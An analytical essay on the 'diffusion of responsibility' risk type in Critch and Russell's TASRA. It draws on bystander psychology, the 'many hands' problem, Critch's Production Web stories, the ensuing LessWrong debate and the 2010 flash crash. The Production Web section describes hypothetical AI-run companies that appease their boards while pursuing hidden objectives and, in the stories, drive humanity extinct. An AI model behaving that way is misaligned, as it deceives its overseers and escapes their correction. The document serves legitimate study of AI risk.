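# Diffusion of responsibility as a societal-scale AI risk: Type 1 in Critch and Russell's TASRA

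## Harm with no single culprit, and the structural view of AI risk (2019)

In *TASRA* (2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, divide large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI) into six types. Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, covers societal-scale harm from automated processes that no one in particular is primarily responsible for creating or deploying. Harm is societal-scale if it affects a whole society, or affects individuals and groups widely enough. The other five types assume a single group of creators, such as a company or an army, and differ in what that group expected or wanted.

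"Responsible" can mean three different things here. Suppose a cook pours sauce from a jar into a dish, and a diner with a nut allergy ends up in hospital. The cook is causally responsible, having brought the harm about. The restaurant's owner was at home that evening but is accountable, because the owner has to answer for the meal to the food inspector and perhaps to a court. The person who deserves blame, in the sense of moral censure, is somebody at the sauce factory who knew about the nuts and left the warning off the label.

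Any of the three can be missing while the others are present. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blame requires both causation and fault. Accountability requires a person or body with an enforceable duty to explain itself to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. A legislature can assign that duty to whoever has the money or the knowledge to bear it, even if they neither caused the harm nor were at fault. So somebody may have to answer for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

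Critch and Russell do not distinguish these senses. Their definition of Type 1 is about responsibility for creating or deploying a process, but in their conclusion they write that such harms may have no single "accountable party or institution that primarily qualifies as blameworthy". Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

### Bystanders

The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" comes from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tried to explain why, according to newspaper reports, 38 New Yorkers had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and done nothing. They put each of 72 students alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone was live at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to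 be listening, so a student could not talk to the other participants or find out what they were doing. Then one of the recorded speakers, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help.

Of the students who believed that they alone could hear this, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out. The share was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. When the experimenters stopped waiting after six minutes, all of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those in the largest group. The samples were small, with 13 students in each of these two conditions. Darley and Latané suggested that listeners in a group shared the duty to act and any blame for not acting, and that each could suppose somebody else had already gone for help. Many of the students who stayed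 put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

The victim was about as likely to get help eventually with five listeners as with one, but help came more slowly. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Darley and Latané give this formula, and with their percentages it yields about 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By their calculation, the chance that the victim had received help 45 seconds into the seizure was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

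In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in several countries. They found that at least one bystander helped in nine out of ten incidents, and that help was more likely when more people were present. They counted even a calming touch as help, and the footage came from inner-city areas full of bars and restaurants. They acknowledge these limits, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*. The Genovese story was also partly wrong, since some neighbours did scare the attacker off or phone the police, according to *Bystander Effect*. The finding that individuals are more reluctant to help when they are in a group has held up better, though the meta-analysis *The Bystander-Effect* found this reluctance weaker when the bystanders knew one another.

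The bystander analogy does not fit TASRA, because in Type 1 responsibility is diffused among the people who make and run the systems that do the harm, whereas Darley and Latané's students had not caused the seizure.

### Many hands

A more closely related idea is the "problem of many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them, even though each has done something.

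Thompson defended personal responsibility and rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever sits at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. He used two criteria for holding a person responsible. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must have acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in a large organisation, because staff are replaceable, but if it excuses one official it also excuses every replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

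Thompson concedes that even after investigators have assigned all the individual fault for an oil spill or a financial crisis, some of the harm will remain unaccounted for. For such cases, he wants organisations to appoint overseers who take responsibility in advance for the organisation's design. If the overseers leave a defect in place, they are clearly to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster.

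The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that owns its software without being liable for it. She argued that many hands occur at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others, finished systems depend on other systems, and hardware faults mix with faults in the code.

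A classic case is Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all contributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the two investigators who analysed the overdoses found it hard to blame a single person. The entry adds that moral responsibility remains in such cases, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

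Machine learning adds to the number of people who may share responsibility for a harm. A small company may build its product on a large company's pre-trained model, which is itself the work of many teams. If the product then treats some group of people unfairly, the fault may lie in the training data, in a vague statement of what the model is for, or in the small company's decision to use it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". That is plausible where contracts, licences and code connect the contributors. But Critch and Russell also consider companies whose only connection is that their systems interact in the same market, which leaves an investigator no supply chain to follow.

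None of these works appears in TASRA's reference list. Critch and Russell cite a short 2019 essay on AI policy for the idea that automated processes can do harm with no one primarily responsible.

### Looking past the last causal step

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized the habit of sorting AI risks into "misuse" and "accidents". Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption. An accident meant that a system behaved in ways nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain. People who look only there find a bad user or a faulty system, so they propose ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment of the guilty. Often the chain is much longer and offers more places to intervene.

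Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as an example. One prominent account of the First World War's origins is that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is better evidence that technology could cause harm in this way than that it did.

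In the structural view, "structure" means the environment and incentives that people act within, and AI and structure affect each other. AI can alter the structure of nuclear deterrence, for example, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a rival find its hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

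Structure also affects how people build and use AI. They give the example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

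This is an odd example of harm without a culprit, because particular people disabled the brake, and the pedestrian might well have lived if they had left it on. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is about the level of risk, which they write would stay basically the same in many situations even if one agent behaved differently. More careful engineers at Uber would have faced the same market and the same worried managers, and so would the engineers at every rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. They offer the claim as the starting assumption of a "structural perspective" and do not try to measure how often it holds.

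Where the structural explanation holds, policymakers can use it to decide where to intervene, but it doesn't excuse the people involved. Thompson rejects the plea that somebody else would have switched off the brake, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not make it. They list legal liability among the tools a state can use to change incentives, which makes accountability part of the structure. (Between states the tools are weaker, because no authority stands above them. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed.) Critch and Russell therefore go further than the essay when they cite it for harm with no one primarily responsible.

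### A third bin, or a way of looking?

Other writers began to treat "structural risk" as a third category beside accident and misuse. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) objected that structure is primarily a perspective, which one can take on any risk by asking what incentives push even competent and well-meaning people towards harm. The Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes. A flood of machine-written misinformation is misuse, but it also has structural causes if researchers released the model because their field rewards publication. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, or how far changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Clarke and Whittlestone still allow for a category of risks in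 which structural causes are especially important, provided that people who use it say so and accept vague borders. In a footnote, they equate their point with Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

Krueger (2023) did not entirely follow this advice in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger states that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of statement Clarke and Whittlestone's post rules out, and then immediately recommends that post as a good primer.

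David Krueger, an AI researcher, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stops them, as he thinks they do with any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. He argues that calling the result an "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which absolves people who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident", he wrote in the discussion below the post. He thinks "misuse" is also the wrong word, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

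Several commenters heard the word "accident" differently. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that if "structural" were dropped, people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. Much of this disagreement is about connotations, and Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy. If two countries' AI systems fought a war and wiped out humanity in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call it either one.

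The law has finer distinctions. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post set out a scale of five levels, and Krueger's post includes a similar slide, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. Applied to the sauce factory, the scale looks like this:

| Level | State of mind | The jar without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The person wants the harm | A worker removes the warning to make allergic customers ill |
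| Oblique intent | The person knows that the harm will come as a side effect | A manager drops the warning to sell more jars, certain that some customers will fall ill |
| Recklessness | The person knows that there is a chance of harm | A manager knows that nuts may have got into a batch and ships it |
| Negligence | The person should have known of the chance | Nobody checks the machines, though any competent packer would |
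| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | Nuts get in through a sealed ingredient that had passed every test |

Most of Krueger's concerns fall in the three middle rows, which the terms "accident" and "misuse" don't cover. The Uber engineers probably belong there too. In replies to comments, Clarke came to doubt that the labels were worth having, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

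The scale is limited for Type 1 because every row describes what one person knew. When harm results from the interaction of many companies' systems, each company may understand only its own part, and a court that considered them one at a time might find nothing worse than negligence. Thompson's standard limits ignorance as an excuse, since an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the particular mistake. The excuse therefore weakens as warnings about a kind of interaction become common knowledge. TASRA's decision tree starts with whether the creators form a unified group, so a harm can be classified as Type 1 before anyone has asked what each contributor knew.

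## Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes and the dispute over them (2021)

On 31 March 2021, two years before TASRA, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled superpowers instead of one. The essay consists mostly of stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch wanted readers to worry less about who does what in these stories and more about the processes behind them.

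Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one friend, the others keep walking and that friend catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different friends can lead and pick the route at different times without affecting where they all have dinner. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant may be harder than talking the whole group out of going. Critch suspects that some routes to human extinction are similar, in that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough to avert them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

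Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" in a comment posted as tkgilbert. The term describes situations that are easier to understand by looking at roles, such as producer and consumer, than at the particular agents who fill them. Gilbert would check whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any one firm did.

### Control loops

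Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. For the walkers, the loop is presumably that a straggler still wants to eat with the others. For an economy, Critch's example is competitive pressure. A company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or closes, whoever runs it. Someone who has identified this loop can predict that faster producers will replace slower ones, including human workers, without knowing which jobs will go first.

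Critch thinks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is fairly agent-agnostic, but that they give too little attention to control loops. Control loops are a useful addition because they make structural claims easier to test. Almost any disaster can be attributed partly to incentives, but a control loop more specifically implies that the process should recover if somebody disturbs it. For the Uber crash, one would want to know whether a new team of engineers under the same managers would also have switched off the brake. Critch's essay has no tests of this kind, and one commenter asked for a study of a single RAAP, covering its cause and the empirical evidence that it exists.

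RAAPs can also be good. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which might keep pace with the technology better than ordinary rule-making. He regards the proposal as an attempt to start a RAAP that protects society. Another example is the "high-reliability organisation", a social science term for an organisation whose routines and feedback keep it running safely. Critch also lists a "race to the bottom" as a RAAP, but notes that other industries have had races to the top and to the middle, so competition between AI companies need not lower safety standards.

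### The Production Web

The first story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly and settle conflicts. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies replace their chief executives with it.

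The most automated companies also make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without input from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

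Each company now roughly maximises production in its own industry, though its real objectives are hidden in large networks of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom. People can buy many goods very cheaply. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A legal case is also hard to bring, because antitrust policy relies on harm to consumers, who are doing well.

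Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anybody. They gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, until humans cannot survive.

Critch tells several versions of this story. In version 1a, above, managers lose their jobs before engineers. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers go first, and the software for managers comes later. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose significance.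 Citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In all three versions, automation increases, people lose control, and humanity dies out.

This shows what Critch means by robustness, but it isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way, since Critch wrote all the versions and chose their ending. Much depends on how strong competitive pressure is. A later reviewer, who called the essay one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, was unconvinced on this point. The reviewer objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors.

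The legal step also needs more work. Antitrust is only one branch of law, and Critch does not explain why nobody could sue a company for draining a town's water supply while courts still had some power over the company.

In Flash War, a much shorter story, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks and are set up to trigger all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and causes a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system retaliates by itself or misinforms human officers who have instructions to retaliate. In both cases, the RAAP is the deterrence of major threats with major threats.

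### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch writes that if the Production Web came true, one could explain the disaster in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant role and none being "primarily causally responsible". This suggests ensuring that every agent has strong enough preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that excluded humans first from control and then from existence. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch considers the explanations compatible, as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of the human body, and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. He leaves the question of what level of pressure would be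 tolerable to future work.

The agent-focused explanation is close to TASRA's later definition of Type 1 but concerns only causal responsibility. It leaves open whether the companies' directors would be accountable or deserve blame.

Competition law complicates the agent-agnostic remedy in practice. tkgilbert thought the most likely path to disaster ran through market failures that might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. Critch, in the discussion below the essay, cited antitrust law as a reason companies might fail to agree to slow down. Both may be right, in which case legislators would have to act against monopolies while allowing agreements on safety.

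### Why would aligned companies ruin their shareholders?

Most of the debate in the comments was about whether the agent-focused remedy would be enough. "Single-single alignment" is the task of getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the systems in the stories plainly fail at this, since they don't pursue the goals of their own users and owners. If they did, the owners could have them design more cooperative AI, and much of the cooperation problem might reduce to single-single alignment.

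Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why any company would maximise production if its shareholders wanted something else. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with the other automated companies and produce at close to maximum efficiency, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food and oxygen became desperately scarce, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive that saw the catastrophe coming wouldn't discuss it with the board.

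(One commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even today. They try to raise the share price, and a company can do that while poisoning the place where its shareholders live.)

Critch replied that the board would already have given up such conversations. At first the automated chief executive holds regular "alignment check-ins" with the board. The directors notice that these meetings slow the company down, so they tell the chief executive to proceed without the meetings. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

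In this version, more people are to blame for the harm than the phrase "no single cause" suggests. The directors ignored a warning. If they understand where this could lead, they are at least reckless, and Thompson's argument rules out the excuse that a rival board would have done the same. No board causes the extinction alone, but a court that read all the boards' minutes would find plenty of fault.

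In the same reply, Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as yes-or-no when it is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1. One to the power of a million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The analogy works only if small errors compound, and companies correct many of their mistakes before they add up. However, a board that has abolished its check-ins has given up one way of correcting them.

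Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree. But he thought the systems in the story were very misaligned, because they could do something much better for their owners, know it, and don't care. He considered keeping a board happy with each decision while drifting away from what it really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He thought the same of a system that does good things only when somebody can check. He wrote that these were central examples of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

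A third commenter suggested that the dispute might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition would cause most of the harm. If each check-in took a large share of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

The practical question behind the dispute was what new researchers should work on. Critch argued that technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies want, so an additional researcher would achieve more by working on how companies and countries could bargain with each other. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the story are trying and failing to make their systems obey. He also expected many customers to be content with a misaligned system that looked good in audits, so commercial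 incentives might not make alignment good enough.

### How quickly would careful owners lose ground?

Critch's deeper worry was that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also care about other things, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano replied that such entities would win "very, very slowly". He wrote that if the average savings rate is 99% and a careful owner saves only 95%, spending the rest on things people value, the owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

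If wealth grows at a rate proportional to savings, the loss is smaller than Christiano stated, so his error made his own argument look weaker than it is. When the whole economy grows by a factor *G*, the careful owner's wealth grows by *G* to the power 0.95/0.99. For *G* = 10,000 that is about 6,900, so the owner's share falls to about 69% of what it was. The economy would have to grow roughly 28 million-fold to halve the share.

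The result depends on the careful owner saving nearly as much as everyone else. Christiano noted that the global savings rate was only about 25%. Under the same assumption, someone who kept saving 25% while the average was 99% would see their share fall to about a thousandth of its original size, though they would still be ten times richer than at the start. Christiano would reply that careful owners can afford to save more, because keeping humans safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such a rich economy. He added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that Critch's story includes little about what happens to taxes.

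Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small burden in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a considerable advantage early on. He imagined two competing cultures, A and B, both of which want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to favour efficient business over those values. It makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B allows one of its own to develop. People in B who want more influence can often get it most easily by copying or investing in the ruthless processes that already work. Those processes become more common, and their similar, simple aims make it easy for them to cooperate.

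Copying explains how a ruthless subculture could spread once it was ahead. Christiano asked how it got ahead, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence. He also doubted that the ruthless processes would cooperate, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection should work against giving them away. Critch answered that automated companies would be better negotiators and could agree on lower prices whenever both sides gained. But this doesn't explain why companies working for human ends couldn't use equally good negotiators.

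The abandoned check-ins are one possible source of the early advantage, since a company that skips them can act faster. But skipping them gives an advantage only if AI systems need frequent human correction to stay on course. If single-single alignment were good enough, a careful company could skip them too, which again supports Christiano's position. At the end of this part of the exchange, Critch planned another post to clear up the main confusions.

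### Would governments let it happen?

In Critch's example, the ruthless subculture grows too subtly for leaders to regulate it in time. The researcher Carl Shulman thought this implausible if AI advisers were honest. He argued that a few great powers control much of the world economy and even more of its AI and computing industries, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about what was coming would tell leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them along with everyone else.

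Shulman argued that these powers are few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected their motivation to be more like that for avoiding nuclear war than for preventing climate change, because the leaders' own lives would be at stake. He made an exception for the case where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone can block them.

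Another commenter proposed a version of Flash War with honest but incompetent advisers. They recommend hair-trigger threats, and leaders trust them because they have done well in other fields. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such poor systems, and he expected a powerful AI to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders could tell how poor the systems were. Shulman granted that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

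Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humanity involuntarily goes extinct. He gave a "unipolar" takeover of the world at most about a 3% chance. These are personal betting odds with no model behind them. Both were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressuring the technology industry. Shulman agreed that a disaster could well involve AI from more than one company or country, but thought reasonably effective single-single alignment would remove most of the risk in either case.

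A week after Critch's essay, Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he said was similar to Critch's in many ways. Rohin Shah reviewed both for the *Alignment Newsletter*. In his reading, Critch tended to present the disaster as a failure of coordination, while Christiano tended to present it as a failure of alignment. Shah thought each story depended on both failures and would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either one or made it much less bad. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought each person's interest in one problem or the other mattered more.

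## Type 1 in the TASRA paper (2023)

Two years after Critch's essay, he and Russell tried to classify large-scale AI harm without leaving anything out. When their paper appeared in June 2023, Critch wrote on the Alignment Forum that he hoped it would make a good case for using "logically exhaustive arguments" to identify risks. The method comes from safety engineering. A fault tree starts from a failure that engineers want to avoid, such as a lift falling, and each branch tests a condition, like whether the cable held or the brake gripped. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the endpoints cover every way the failure could happen.

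TASRA's decision tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society. Five questions follow, and the user stops at the first "no".

| Question | Answer | Type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1: diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading algorithms crash the stock market |
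| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2: bigger than expected | An advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit work or college together |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3: worse than expected | An email assistant learns that nervous users rely on it more, and people come to distrust each other |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | No | 4: willful indifference | A company puts off fixing software that creates problems only its own products can solve |
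| Were they mainly state actors? | No | 5: criminal weaponization | Somebody makes a delivery drone carry explosives |
| Were they mainly state actors? | Yes | 6: state weaponization | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Every harm falls into exactly one row of the taxonomy. Critch and Russell admit that this alone is not much of an achievement, since one could also sort harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They write that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions.

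The tree loses some information that engineers usually keep. An ordinary fault tree can join two branches with an "and" to show that both the cable and the brake had to fail, but TASRA's questions can't be joined this way. If ten companies each knowingly accept a danger to the public, most people would call all ten willfully indifferent. But the answer to the first question is "no", so the harm is Type 1 and the question about intent never comes up.

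### Two claims in one definition

Critch and Russell add to their definition of Type 1 that the harm may even come about "as a result of the absence of responsibility". That is, the lack of anyone primarily responsible may cause the harm rather than just accompany it, for instance because nobody had the job of watching for it.

If a lack of responsibility causes harm, a legislature can prevent some of that harm by making someone responsible. But if it only accompanies the harm, naming a responsible party may give victims someone to sue without making them any safer. TASRA gives no separate argument that the lack of responsibility causes the harm.

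Type 1 is also partly a catch-all. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. Those types depend on what the creators intended or expected, but when many systems with different objectives interact, there may be no shared intention. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for overlooking this.

### The flash crash of 2010

The paper's one real incident under Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to Critch and Russell, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, and humans were able to "intervene afterward and reverse the damage". The official joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), differs on the claim about human intervention, judging by the long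 summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Markets were already nervous that day about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts but soon began selling, and were then rapidly passing the same contracts to one another. Trading volume rose, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

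At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. People had installed the mechanism beforehand, but it acted without their intervention. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

People had more influence on individual stocks, and at first they made things worse. Many firms' systems had paused themselves so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff suspected bad data, others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With hardly any buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Trading became orderly again as people finished their checks, and by about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled over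 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. These cancellations are the clearest case of humans reversing damage, but they affected a small part of the market. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The two halves of the crash give the causal claim modest support. In E-Mini futures, one exchange could halt all trading, and the fall ended within seconds. Stocks traded in many places, and each firm decided for itself whether to stop trading. The firms' simultaneous withdrawal caused a second crisis. The markets also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

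The fund seems to have been more than one small contributor to the crash among hundreds. When the same fund company sold on this scale before, it used a mix of manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in 20 minutes. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, while regulators estimated that long-term investors as a whole had sold 30,000 more than they bought. Without the fund's order there would have been no such excess if everyone else had traded exactly as they did, although other traders would have acted differently.

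The exchange disagreed. In a reply reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the order legitimate hedging that made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and pointed out that market sentiment had turned negative well before the order. The regulators did not name the fund company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported the company's defence that it had been one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract and had not intended to disrupt the market. This is close to the many-hands excuse that Thompson rejected. When the report came out, the regulators' staff would not say whether they were investigating the order, according to MarketWatch.

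Navinder Sarao, who traded partly from his home in west London, did end up in court. He "spoofed" the market by placing orders he planned to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching on one of his spoofing programs about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it was running, its fake orders averaged over 20% of all the sell orders on the book. The CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which he admitted manipulating the E-Mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. The settlement included more than $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban.

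However, the spoofing charge Sarao pleaded guilty to concerned a day in March 2014, and the facts he admitted in the criminal case do not include causing the 2010 crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused it. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they attributed the crash to market conditions and a large sell order executed disruptively, much as the regulators had. In January 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention; he had already spent four months in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

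Sarao was held accountable for fraud, but it is doubtful that he caused the crash. The fund company probably had a larger causal role, but no obvious wrongful intent. The crash is therefore a fair example of harm without one accountable party, though a weaker example of harm in which no single decision mattered much. It also shows that regulators can act without settling who was at fault. Within months, the SEC approved a trial scheme to pause trading in a major stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% in five minutes, regardless of whose algorithms had moved it.

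### Self-Fulfilling Pessimism

The first of the paper's two fictional stories about Type 1 is slower. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about a person from public or purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Courts and regulators struggle to ban it on privacy grounds because the data are public. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to prioritise investigations, and since unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests spreads on social media, the algorithm learns from it, and the people arrested have even more trouble finding work.

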